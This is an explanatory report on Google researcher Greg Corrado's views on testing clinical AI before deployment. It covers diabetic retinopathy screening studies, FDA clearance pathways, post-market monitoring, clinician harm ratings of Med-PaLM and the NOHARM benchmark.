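# Greg Corrado on how clinical AI should be evaluated before deployment

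## Who Greg Corrado is and where he has set out his views

Greg Corrado is an American neuroscientist and computer scientist who helped found Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and later led the company's research on artificial intelligence (AI) in health care. He sees measured accuracy as the starting point for evaluating clinical AI. He also wants evidence from real use before anyone relies on a system for patients, and continued measurement after release. He has put his name to versions of this position since 2019, while the systems have changed from programs that grade photographs to programs that write paragraphs.

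### From neuroscience to health AI

Corrado studied physics at Princeton and took a doctorate in neuroscience at Stanford, where he built mathematical models of how the primate brain chooses between options of different value. He worked briefly at IBM, joined Google in 2010 and started Google Brain with Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng. His best-known early products were not medical. *Modern AI and the state of interdisciplinary exchange with neuroscience*, Stanford's notice for a talk he gave in 2018, credits him with work on RankBrain, which helps order Google's search results, and Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails. A company can release products like these early and fix them in use, because a clumsy suggested reply wastes only a second or two. In much of what he has since said about medicine, he argues that this approach does not work there.

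Google called Corrado its Head of Health AI in 2023, and GV, the venture-capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, added "at Google Health" to the title when it interviewed him for the podcast episode *Being Human in the Age of AI* (2023). But Google had formally dismantled its Google Health division in 2021 and spread the units across the company, as Axios reported in *Google exec lays out dispersed health strategy* (2024), so the title describes a research role more than the command of a division. Google's 2024 press kit, *Speaker bios headshots*, lists him as Distinguished Scientist and Senior Director at Google Research, his latest dated title. His staff page, Google Research's *Greg Corrado*, was still online in late November 2026, so he seems to still work there, although the page's biography is old and doesn't mention health.

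### What he has said, and when

In April 2019 National Public Radio (NPR) broadcast a report on Google's health plans, which member station Michigan Public carries online as *Google Searches For Ways To Put Artificial Intelligence To Use* (2019). Corrado told the reporter that new technologies should pass through the scientific community first and then the clinical community.

The fullest written statement followed in October 2019, when Christopher Kelly, Alan Karthikesalingam, Mustafa Suleyman, Corrado and Dominic King published *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* in BMC Medicine. They reviewed other people's studies and set out the evidence hospitals and regulators should want, chiefly tests on new patients.

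Most of the rest dates from 2023, when chatbots had made medical AI a public subject. In February, Corrado and Yossi Matias, then a vice president of engineering and research, described a year of health projects in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (Corrado and Matias, 2023). It is a company review, the eighth part of a series, and most of it covers work in progress: mammography software, ultrasound that a midwife could run from a phone, and Med-PaLM, an experimental large language model for medical questions. (A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt.) The review also contains some firm statements on testing, including a contrast with the "launch and iterate" approach of consumer software.

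The March post, *Our latest health AI research updates* (Matias and Corrado, 2023), is shorter and more of an announcement. It listed new partners and results on the day of The Check Up, Google's yearly health event. It is also the source of the phrase "move slow and test things", a reversal of Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things". Matias and Corrado wrote that Google had taken this approach "to prove efficacy, equity, helpfulness and safety above all". They were describing the company's past conduct and attached no rule to it, such as a minimum number of patients or a list of required tests.

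The slogan is about testing more than slowness, and Corrado and Matias's own examples from February show how much "slow" can vary. Six years passed between Google's first paper on software for diabetic eye disease and a study of its accuracy in community screening. In mammography, two and a half years passed between the first research and a partnership with iCAD, a software vendor, to start building the technology into products. Corrado and Matias presented the shorter interval as a success and wrote of a "need for accelerated release" in cancer screening, since patients lose out while they wait.

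In July 2023 the Wall Street Journal quoted Corrado on Med-PaLM 2, which Google was then piloting at the Mayo Clinic. He did not yet want this kind of technology "in my family's healthcare journey", but he also said that it takes the places in health care where AI can help and "expands them by 10-fold". Slashdot's *Google Is Testing Its Medical AI Chatbot At the Mayo Clinic* included both remarks. Shin (2023), in *Google wants its A.I. to transform health care next*, reported only the first in Fortune. The office of US Senator Mark Warner raised that same remark with Google in its August *Letter to Google on Med-PaLM 2* (2023), attributing it to "a senior research director". Omitting the second remark makes Corrado sound, wrongly, like a sceptic about the whole enterprise.

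The GV interview came out on 2 August 2023 and is the longest text in which he speaks alone. It covers bias, monitoring, explanations for doctors and "groundedness", his term for how closely output keeps to checkable facts of the case. The last item, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), is dated 15 May 2024 and introduced a new family of medical models and the two technical papers behind it. Joëlle Barral was a senior director at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory.

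There seem to be no interviews with Corrado or posts signed by him from 2025 or 2026. Google Research lists papers he co-authored up to 2025 but none from 2026. Hassidim and Chou (2026) signed *Google Research at The Check Up*, the March 2026 post describing the company's health research. Corrado's July 2023 caution was about a model from that year. As far as the public record shows, he has not applied it to anything Google sells now.

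### How much weight the record can bear

Only the interviews give Corrado's own words. He is the fourth of five authors on the BMC Medicine paper, all of whom worked at Google Health or DeepMind at the time. He put his name to the paper's argument, but it is risky to credit him with any particular sentence. The same applies to the three company posts, which communications colleagues presumably read before publication.

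He also speaks for a company with a large commercial interest in health care. In the 2019 radio report, the industry analyst John Moore said health care made up about 20 percent of the US economy and thought Google's investment was likely in the billions of dollars. (The reporter disclosed that Google also gives money to NPR.) In the same post as the slogan, Matias and Corrado announced an agreement with the Mayo Clinic to explore, among other things, commercialising a model that helps plan radiotherapy. Corrado and Barral wrote that Med-Gemini was not for sale, but invited Google Cloud's health care customers to help explore what it could do.

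Google now openly sells AI to the healthcare industry. Kurian (2026), the head of Google Cloud, launched a product for the industry on 10 November 2026 in *Introducing Gemini for healthcare*. Gioino (2026) reported in *Google launches Gemini for healthcare* that the hospital group Northwell hoped the product would cut wasted spending. The launch was Google's, and Corrado has made no known statement about it.

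The podcast also came from within Alphabet, which owns both Google and GV. Neither host asked Corrado about a Google system that had disappointed in practice.

None of this makes the argument wrong, and anyone can check the case for testing on new patients against studies by people with no tie to Google. The commercial interest matters more for claims about Google's own conduct, especially "move slow and test things", because only the company's actions can support them. It may also have influenced the standard, since a rich company can pay for long trials more easily than a start-up can. The remark about his family is somewhat more credible because it can hardly have helped to sell Med-PaLM 2, but he was sharing a feeling with a newspaper and offered no data to support it.

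### Programs that recognise and programs that write

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each of a few fixed labels. Given a photograph of the retina, it might return 0.83 for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. The developers choose a cut-off, and every photograph that scores above it counts as positive. To train the program, they feed it thousands of photographs that doctors have already graded and adjust it until its scores match the grades. To test it, they have specialists grade photographs that weren't used in training and count how often the program agrees. The specialists may be wrong or disagree with each other, but their grades still give the developers something to check the program's results against.

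Talking to GV, Corrado described the move to LLMs as one from "pattern recognition" to "pattern production and continuation". He said AI systems now had "the gift of gab" and could, for example, help draft a medical note. Generated text is hard to test because many different answers can be acceptable. In an example from Corrado and Matias, someone asks Med-PaLM whether stress can cause nosebleeds, and the model replies that it can and describes some possible mechanisms. A bad answer might include an invented claim among accurate ones, or might be accurate throughout but omit the advice to see a doctor. A multiple-choice exam avoids this problem, but it doesn't test the free text that people will actually read. Corrado and Barral used standard benchmarks for closed questions and panels of specialists for generated text, and they called the evaluation of generated text "still in its infancy".

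The other difficulty is that an LLM can do many jobs, while a mammogram classifier only reads mammograms. The same LLM can draft a clinic note and answer a worried parent, and a good result on the first task is little evidence that it will do well on the second. Corrado told GV that he did not think anyone could declare a system free of bias for every possible application, but that one can pick a specific application and measure there. He was talking about AI in general, with mammography as his example, but the point applies more strongly to a system with no fixed task. Some systems also do both kinds of work. Med-Gemini, for example, sorts medical images into categories and writes radiology reports, so the choice of test depends on the task, and one product may need both kinds of test.

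### The vocabulary of testing

Every system is tested for an intended use, meaning a stated task, users and patients. A retinal classifier tested for nurses screening adults with diabetes has not been shown to work for children or for a different eye disease.

A retrospective study tests a system on data collected and labelled in the past. The papers that Google Research lists under Corrado's name include one by Rikhye and colleagues (2025), who tested a skin-condition model on 2,500 old cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco. The model was developed on telemedicine cases, so their study also comes close to external validation, which means testing a system on data, old or new, from institutions that supplied none of its training data.

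In a prospective study, researchers plan the test in advance and run it on new patients as they arrive. If chance decides which patients or clinicians use the system, the study is a randomised controlled trial. Without random assignment, the people who get the new system may differ from the rest, for instance by attending a better hospital, and nobody can then tell which difference produced the result. Friedewald and colleagues (2025), who also included Corrado, enrolled 1,000 people who came for mammograms and assigned some to a group in which AI picked out scans for a radiologist to read during the same visit.

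Post-market monitoring means tracking how a medical product performs after its release. Brant and colleagues (2025), again including Corrado, did this for ARDA, Google's retinal classifier, after it had screened 600,000 people in India. In their sample, 3,941 patients had readable photographs, and 146 of these had severe retinopathy. Sensitivity, the share of sick people a test flags, was 97.0%, or about 142 of the 146. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom a test clears, was 96.4%, so ARDA wrongly flagged about 137 of the 3,795 patients without severe retinopathy, nearly as many as it correctly flagged.

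The classifier raised roughly 279 flags for severe disease, and only about half were correct. Brant and colleagues put this share, called the positive predictive value, at 50.7%. Some of the other people flagged may have had milder disease, so a false flag was not always a wasted referral. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, positive predictive value depends directly on how common the disease is. In a population with a tenth as much severe retinopathy, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 9%. A clinic that had read only those two high percentages would be surprised by how large a share of its flags were false. All three measures require yes-or-no results, so they suit an LLM when it chooses between fixed options but can't be applied directly when it explains a symptom such as a nosebleed.

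## From accuracy on past data to prospective studies and regulatory review

A clinical AI system can do well in one kind of test and badly in the next. Kelly and colleagues, including Corrado, discussed most of these tests in 2019 but did not put them in a strict order. Six weeks later, two Google Health researchers, Liu and Chen (2019), described a rough order in *Lessons Learned from Developing ML for Healthcare*: choose a clinical problem, check the system on several independent datasets, study it in real care, get regulatory approval, and keep monitoring it in use. They thanked Corrado for advice, but he was not a co-author of the post.

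### What the system is for

Every later step in the evaluation depends on the system's intended use, although Corrado found that doctors don't always keep to it. He told GV that nobody can declare a system unbiased for every application. He suggested comparing the people a system will serve with the people in its training data and looking for missing groups or conditions. Each time the system moves to a new population or task, its developers need more data and new measures of bias.

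Kelly and colleagues asked for separate results by age, ethnicity, sex, social background and location. They cited programs that classified moles as benign or malignant about as well as dermatologists, but performed worse on darker skin because most of the training photographs showed fair-skinned patients. An overall accuracy figure or a breakdown by age alone would not show that difference.

### Tests on past data

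A retrospective study is cheap, but it can miss that a system reaches the right label for a bad reason. Kelly and colleagues described a program that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it, and another that had learned to associate portable X-ray machines with pneumonia. Old cases from the same hospital involve the same rulers and machines, so the system still scores well on them.

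External validation catches some of these shortcuts, because another hospital has different equipment and habits. It was rare in 2019. Kelly and colleagues cited a review of 516 studies of AI for medical imaging, only 6% of which included external validation. They also cited a chest X-ray system whose specificity ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five independent datasets, using the same cut-off each time.

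Some assumed figures show how much that range matters. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease, with a system whose sensitivity is 90%. The system flags 45 of the 50. With a specificity of 1.000, it flags none of the 950 healthy people, so every flag is right and the positive predictive value is 100%. With a specificity of 0.566, it wrongly flags 43.4% of them, or about 412 people. The positive predictive value is then 45 ÷ (45 + 412), or about 10%. Doctors would have to follow up about ten people to find each sick one, even if the system had shown perfect specificity on data from elsewhere.

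A hospital therefore needs figures for its own patients. Kelly and colleagues proposed that each health care provider build an independent test set from a representative sample of its own cases, with no extra sick patients added, and keep developers from training on it. The provider could give developers a separate batch of local data for fine-tuning, then test every competing product on the same hidden cases.

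*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar evaluation in northern India. The researchers photographed the eyes of 250 people with diabetes and ran three commercial programs on the pictures. Specificity ranged from 14% to 96%. One program reported disease in 446 of 500 eyes, while the reference grader found it in 133. The researchers chose the program with 96% specificity, although it missed almost a third of the diseased eyes. A fourth program, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already approved, dropped out after early results showed low specificity.

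The proposal is harder to carry out for rarer conditions. At 5% prevalence, a sample of 250 people would include about 12 with the condition, too few to measure sensitivity precisely. A small clinic may struggle to collect and grade a much larger sample.

### Tests on new patients

More past data can't close the gap completely. Corrado told GV that the datasets behind AI systems are "always retrospective" and that people chose their cases as examples to learn from. A prospective study includes patients as they arrive, even those whose photographs come out blurred. Kelly and colleagues expected most systems to do worse under these conditions. But a prospective study of accuracy can't show whether patients end up better off, because that requires comparing them with similar patients treated without the system.

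Kelly and colleagues' main warning here came from INFANT, a randomised controlled trial of software that interprets fetal heart-rate traces during labour. The researchers found no improvement in outcomes for mothers or babies. An accurate alarm helps only if staff would otherwise have missed the problem and can still act on it. After the FDA approved computer-aided mammography in the late 1990s, researchers found that it also failed to improve outcomes and significantly raised the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests.

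Even with more trials, it remains a concern that accurate tools may not help patients. Marwaha and Kvedar (2022), in *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact*, discussed a review of 65 randomised trials of AI prediction tools. In nearly 40% of the trials, the tool brought no clinical benefit over standard care. The tools had generally scored well in earlier validation, with a median of 0.83 on a common accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other trials did not all show that patients became healthier, because many researchers measured performance on a task instead, such as how often doctors found growths during a colonoscopy.

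Kelly and colleagues wanted future trials to measure clinical outcomes. They called peer-reviewed randomised trials the gold standard, but accepted that these "may not always be appropriate or feasible". A trial that follows people until they go blind or develop cancer can take many years. Marwaha and Kvedar suggested using insurance claims and hospital records alongside trials, which would be faster and cheaper. But hospitals that adopt AI early probably differ from the rest in other ways, and researchers may not know about all the differences they have to adjust for.

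### What US regulators require

As of 2026, the FDA does not generally require a company to prove that an AI device improves patients' outcomes before selling it. The main route to market is the 510(k) pathway, in which the company shows "substantial equivalence" to an existing device. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) objected in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that the existing device may also have weak evidence behind it, so the lack of evidence carries over from one product to the next.

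The De Novo pathway, for novel devices, is stricter because the company has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. IDx-DR was the first AI system for diabetic eye disease to get through it, in 2018, after a prospective trial with 900 primary-care patients. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Duggal and colleagues noted that the FDA's benchmarks were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Even here, the benchmarks concerned how well the system found disease, and the company did not have to show that fewer patients lost their sight.

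Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication from such a trial, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026). Researchers had evaluated just three for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Companies led 32 of the 34 trials. The search relied on PubMed, a database of medical papers, and on trial links in the FDA's summaries, so it probably missed some studies, but it would have to have missed hundreds to change the conclusion that few of these devices have been tested in prospective trials.

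Corrado and Matias wrote in 2023 that developers must show regulators that any health care technology is safe and effective before it is deployed. This overstates what happens with most AI devices in the United States, because the company's main task is to compare its device with an older product.

The FDA has not yet decided what it will require of devices that use generative AI. On 18 August it issued a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) that covers risk assessment, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards but imposes no requirements. It accepted comments until 19 October.

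### Watching a system after release

Corrado told GV that he wanted continuous checks on whether an AI system still behaves as expected, and that it is not something to put into the world and then "forget about". These checks would extend the post-market monitoring that already exists for medical devices. Kelly and colleagues had argued in 2019 that monitoring is needed because patients and medical practice change over time, and because a new AI tool can itself change practice, so that later cases no longer resemble the training data. For systems that keep learning, they preferred periodic updates, each made after a full evaluation, to continuous small changes that might make the system worse without anyone noticing.

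Corrado also co-wrote *Lessons learned from translating AI from development to deployment in healthcare* (Widner, Virmani and colleagues, 2023), which draws on Google's experience with ARDA, its retinal classifier. Google's summary of the lessons, *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, includes "Launch means success" among the myths.

Slides by the Google researcher Dale Webster in *GenAI & PMM* (Webster, 2022) outline the procedure. The company collects images and the model's grades from each area where the system is in use. Human graders assess a random sample, and the developers look for trends on a dashboard. The sample has to be random because graders who checked only flagged cases would never find disease the system had missed. This monitoring compares the model's grades with the human graders' but doesn't follow patients to see what became of them.

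Corrado also told GV that progress in health AI needs "the right kind of speedometer and braking system". Monitoring can serve as the speedometer, but he did not say what results should lead a hospital to slow or stop its use of AI.

### Diabetic eye disease, from 2016 to 2025

Google's eye software has gone through most of this sequence. Its developers trained the 2016 algorithm on more than 128,000 retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had graded. They reported results at two cut-offs, one that missed less disease and one that raised fewer false alarms. Brant, Singh and colleagues compared their results with the main earlier ones in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), and none of the studies they listed was a randomised trial.

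| Publication and country | Design | Size | What the software looked for | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, United States | Retrospective | 4,997 patients | Disease that needs referral | 90.3% or 97.5% | 98.1% or 93.4% |
| 2019, Thailand | Retrospective | 25,326 images | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| 2019, India (two sites) | Prospective | 3,049 patients | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 88.9% and 92.1% | 92.2% and 95.2% |
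| 2022, Thailand | Prospective | 7,651 patients | Sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| 2025, India | After release | 4,537 patients | Sight-threatening disease | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the target condition differs between them. Still, accuracy seems to have fallen only modestly when the software was used on new patients, and the bigger problems were practical.

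Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The nurses often worked quickly in poor light, and the software rejected photographs below a certain quality. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), and those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Slow internet connections delayed the rest. One nurse said her clinic had managed only ten patients in two hours. But when everything worked, a patient could in principle have a result in ten minutes, while the old system of sending photographs to a specialist took up to ten weeks.

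As a result, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Sensitivity figures for readable photographs would not have shown the problem.

The prospective study reported in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) ran alongside this fieldwork. Between December 2018 and March 2020, the team used the software at nine primary-care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. Patients got a recommendation on the spot, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The software caught 91.4% of the sight-threatening cases and the specialists caught 84.8%, with almost the same specificity. That is good evidence of accuracy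 in working clinics. But all the patients went through the software, so the study compares two sets of readings of the same photographs and does not show whether the programme saved anyone's sight.

Brant and colleagues studied ARDA after its release, using random samples of photographs taken about once a quarter from 45 Indian sites between 2019 and 2023. Three US ophthalmologists graded each photograph. ARDA still classified 20.9% of the photographs as unreadable for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for the human graders. Among patients over 60, ARDA classified about a third as unreadable, roughly double the share for younger patients. This difference matters for screening because diabetic retinopathy usually develops after years of diabetes.

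ARDA left none of the 146 severe cases without a referral. It graded four of them too low, but still high enough to be referred. With no misses in 146 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. Brant and colleagues also left out photographs on which the graders could not agree, which may have made the software look more accurate than it is. They estimated that ARDA had led to the referral of at least 22,200 people with severe disease since 2019.

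A referral also may not lead to treatment. Duggal and colleagues chose a different program and used it in a health centre in Punjab, where 64 people received referrals. A month later, the team reached 28 of them by phone, and only nine had seen an ophthalmologist. Eleven said they had not gone because of the harvest.

### The cost of waiting

Corrado and Matias called for faster release of AI for breast and lung cancer screening. They reasoned that early detection is key, so more accurate and more widely available screening would improve outcomes. They wanted to speed up release by partnering with established medical-technology companies, which can add the AI to products they already sell, apply for clearance and offer the updated products to their existing customers.

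Their evidence for the shortcut is weaker than it looks, because the six years for eye disease ended with a finished study and the two and a half for mammography ended with only an agreement to start work. Patients with diabetes also waited less than six years. Google noted that in 2018 ARDA received its CE mark, which allows a medical device to be sold in Europe. By January 2019, it was being used to screen people in India, three years before the Thai prospective results came out. As a safeguard, ophthalmologists examined the patients at the Indian hospitals and remotely reviewed cases from the smaller vision centres, but patients at the diabetes clinics had only the photograph and ARDA's grade.

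The medical half of the argument assumes that better accuracy leads to better outcomes. In 2019, Kelly and colleagues, including Corrado, warned about this assumption, using mammography as one example. They added that a more sensitive system might find more of the less severe cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form of breast cancer, and so lead to more treatment with little benefit. Only evidence can show whether delaying the product would lead to avoidable deaths or spare women extra recalls and unnecessary treatment. A partnership can speed up integration and sales, but researchers still need to follow the women in a trial for years.

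The case for speed is stronger where patients would otherwise get little or no screening than where a radiologist already reads every mammogram. When Google's trials began, Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes. About half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, go blind within five years.

Industry still makes the argument about delay. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device manufacturers among others, warned the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients, though it also said that rules could be wrong "in either direction".

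Abulibdeh and colleagues have suggested a compromise, which the medical reference service epocrates summarised. Companies would test on representative past data before clearance, run prospective studies in working clinics around the time of clearance, and complete outcome trials at several centres afterwards. Patients could then use a promising product before the outcome trials were finished. The risk is that a company already selling its product has little reason to finish them. Abulibdeh and colleagues also want insurers to tie payment to demonstrated clinical benefit, which would give companies a financial reason to complete the trials.

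## How clinicians rate the harm in a medical chatbot's answers

Corrado and Matias wrote in February 2023 that a passing mark on medical exam questions "falls well short" of the safety and accuracy that real use requires. They were commenting on a result from their own company, Google, whose researchers had given a language model called Flan-PaLM multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model got 67.6% right, above the pass mark of about 60%. But when it answered ordinary health questions in its own words, clinicians judged that 29.7% of the answers could lead to harm.

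Both figures come from Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, a Nature paper whose 32 authors include Corrado. They noted that exam questions are easier than clinical work because experts write up the case and usually make sure one answer is best. Someone who asks a search engine "Is blood in phlegm serious?" gives no age, smoking history or test results. So the researchers also had clinicians judge free-text answers, including how much harm acting on them might cause.

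### How the Med-PaLM ratings worked

The researchers made Med-PaLM by adapting Flan-PaLM with a few worked examples that clinicians helped prepare. To test it, they picked 140 questions at random from three collections. A hundred were common health searches, 20 came from people who had written to the US National Library of Medicine, and 20 were about medicines. A panel of clinicians, Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM each answered the questions.

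A different panel of nine clinicians in the United States, Britain and India rated the answers without knowing where each came from. They judged whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, whether it contained anything wrong or inappropriate, whether it left out something important, and whether any of it was inaccurate for a particular group of patients. They also looked for signs of good or bad comprehension, recall and reasoning. Only one clinician rated each answer.

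To rate harm, the raters imagined that a patient or doctor had acted on the answer. They scored how severe the resulting physical or mental harm could be (none, mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening, or death) and, separately, how likely it was. The severity scale came from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and normally applies to harm that occurs during care. Singhal and colleagues warned that physicians often disagree about the severity of even that harm, although they know far more about its circumstances. They called their own ratings "subjective estimates", partly because they had not tied the test to a specific intended use.

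Five people in India with no medical training also rated whether the answers were helpful.

| Rating | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

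Med-PaLM roughly matched the clinicians on consensus and harm but made far more errors. About 26 of its 140 answers contained something incorrect or inappropriate, compared with two of the clinicians' answers. Since only about eight of Med-PaLM's answers could lead to harm, the raters must have judged at least 18 of the faulty ones harmless. They may well have been right, because a wrong detail about how a drug works might not change what a patient does. But the low harm figure then depends heavily on one person's view of which errors matter. Singhal and colleagues suggested that Med-PaLM omitted less than Flan-PaLM because it wrote longer answers, which also gave it more chances to be wrong.

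### A difference of one answer

The harm figures in the press made Med-PaLM look slightly safer than the clinicians. Bloomberg's *Google’s AI for Medicine Shows Clinical Answers More Than 90% Accurate* (2023) reported that 5.8% of Med-PaLM's answers could cause harm, against 6.5% of the clinicians'. The preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), had given 6.0% for Med-PaLM and 6.5% for the clinicians. The final paper gives 5.9% for Med-PaLM and 5.7% for the clinicians, which makes the clinicians look slightly safer.

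With 140 answers, Med-PaLM's apparent lead of 0.7 percentage points amounts to about one answer, which one clinician had rated. The 0.2-point gap in the final paper is less than one answer. With about eight potentially harmful answers out of 140, the true rate for either Med-PaLM or the clinicians could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 11%. The study supports the claim that Med-PaLM was much safer than Flan-PaLM, but it doesn't show whether Med-PaLM was safer than a doctor.

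That range accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. It does not include disagreement between raters, which can't be measured when each answer has only one rater. Singhal and colleagues had reduced such disagreement beforehand by having three clinicians rate 25 answers from each collection and refining the instructions until their ratings converged. They still listed the use of one rater per answer as a limitation of the study and wanted a much larger and more diverse panel.

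The study also had no patients. A real patient might misread the answer, ignore its advice to see a doctor, or mention a second symptom that changes what the right answer is, and a clinician reading the text can only guess how often these things would happen.

### Med-PaLM 2 and Corrado's family

Google's next version, Med-PaLM 2, scored 85% on exam-style questions when Matias and Corrado announced it in March 2023, and Bloomberg later gave the figure as 86.5%. Matias and Corrado wrote in the announcement that clinicians and lay people had tested Google's models against 14 criteria. They also wrote that the company had found "significant gaps" in the models' answers to medical questions, but didn't describe them. Bloomberg reported that Med-PaLM 2 was no better than its predecessor at avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant information, although raters more often judged its answers to carry a low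 risk of harm.

The researchers also changed the test in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), where physicians compared pairs of answers to 1,066 questions, one by Med-PaLM 2 and one by a physician. They judged that the physician's answer could do greater harm in 41.8% of cases and Med-PaLM 2's in 6.4%, and called the rest a tie. This is much stronger evidence than a difference of one answer, though a comparison doesn't show that either answer is safe.

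Harm ratings also vary with the questions. The researchers wrote some questions about health equity that they expected to draw out harmful or biased answers. On these, raters saw some potential for harm in 23.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers and about 42% of the original Med-PaLM's. The original Med-PaLM's rate was roughly seven times its rate on the 140 ordinary questions. Some raters differed between the two sets of questions, but the questions themselves probably explain most of a gap that large. A chatbot's harm rate is therefore hard to interpret without the questions used to measure it.

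Corrado, who worked on Med-PaLM 2, knew these results when he said in July 2023 that he would not yet want such technology in his family's care. Physicians had by then preferred the model's answers to other physicians' on eight of nine criteria, as Shin noted. In the February review, Corrado and Matias had similarly called the original Med-PaLM a tool for researchers and "not a finished medical question answering product".

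Corrado also estimated that the technology makes AI useful in ten times as many places in health care, but he gave no count to support this. By his own standard, ten times as many uses would require about ten times as much testing.

### West's objection

Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, told Bloomberg that publication in a scientific journal was not enough to justify using Med-PaLM in real health care. She wanted the system tested at each hospital, especially where a hospital customises it. She said that without a requirement for independent testing, the public has to rely on the company's word that it has evaluated its product properly.

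Corrado agrees with much of this in his own publications. Singhal and colleagues, including Corrado, called for rigorous quality assessment in different clinical settings, and in 2019 Corrado and his co-authors had proposed that hospitals keep independent local test sets. None of these texts presents publication in a journal as sufficient reason to deploy a system.

Corrado and Matias wrote that technology companies should not validate medical AI alone and should work closely with "expert health partners". But a partner that the company chose, and that may hope to profit from the product, is not an independent tester in West's sense. They also relied on regulators to require proof of safety and effectiveness, but US regulators demand less of most AI devices than that implies. West's point about mandates therefore remains largely unanswered. Testing a chatbot locally would also be expensive,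 because each hospital would have to pay clinicians to rate the answers.

### Measuring harm outside Google

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a newer benchmark, makes some of that work reusable. It uses 100 cases in which a primary-care doctor at Stanford had sent a specialist a written question about a patient, with details changed so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, it lists the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug, 4,249 in all.

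Three physicians independently scored every action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means a doctor should recommend the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A score of 3 or less means recommending the action is an error of commission. Scores of 1 and 9 mark errors that could do severe harm, but an error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed. An automated grader then checks which actions appear in a model's answer, so researchers can test a new model without assembling another panel.

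The physicians' scores for actions that were clearly right or wrong fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. But a two-point difference on the nine-point scale can separate mild from severe harm, so Wu and colleagues required unanimity. The automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

Researchers tested 20 recent language models and four AI tools built for clinicians. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which readers can easily miss because an answer that leaves out an urgent test may still look complete. All the systems did worse when the researchers added case details that should not have affected the advice.

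Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. An imperfect system might therefore be an improvement for patients who would otherwise wait months for a specialist. In a randomised study by the same team, 101 physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, although many of the AI systems scored higher on their own.

These rates are not comparable with Med-PaLM's 5.9% because the NOHARM cases are difficult questions from doctors and the grader is strict, often marking advice as missing when an answer only implies it. The benchmark is mostly independent of Google, but Adam Rodman, one of its senior authors, also helped lead Google's study of its conversational medical AI, AMIE. He listed an affiliation with Google Research in that study.

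Harm ratings have also revealed problems in one of Google's newer systems, a personal health agent that analyses sleep and activity data from wearable devices and offers coaching. In *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, Diaz (2026) reported in October on a Nature study in which the agent did better than Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, on personal health tasks. But 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps. That percentage alone doesn't distinguish a missing caution from dangerous advice. Corrado is probably not an author, since Google Research lists no 2026 papers under his name.

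### AMIE and its first real patients

Until 2025, Google had tested AMIE mainly in simulations, including consultations with actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Corrado is not an author of this preprint, but Matias and Barral are. The Lancet published the study in October 2026, and Google announced it on 8 October.

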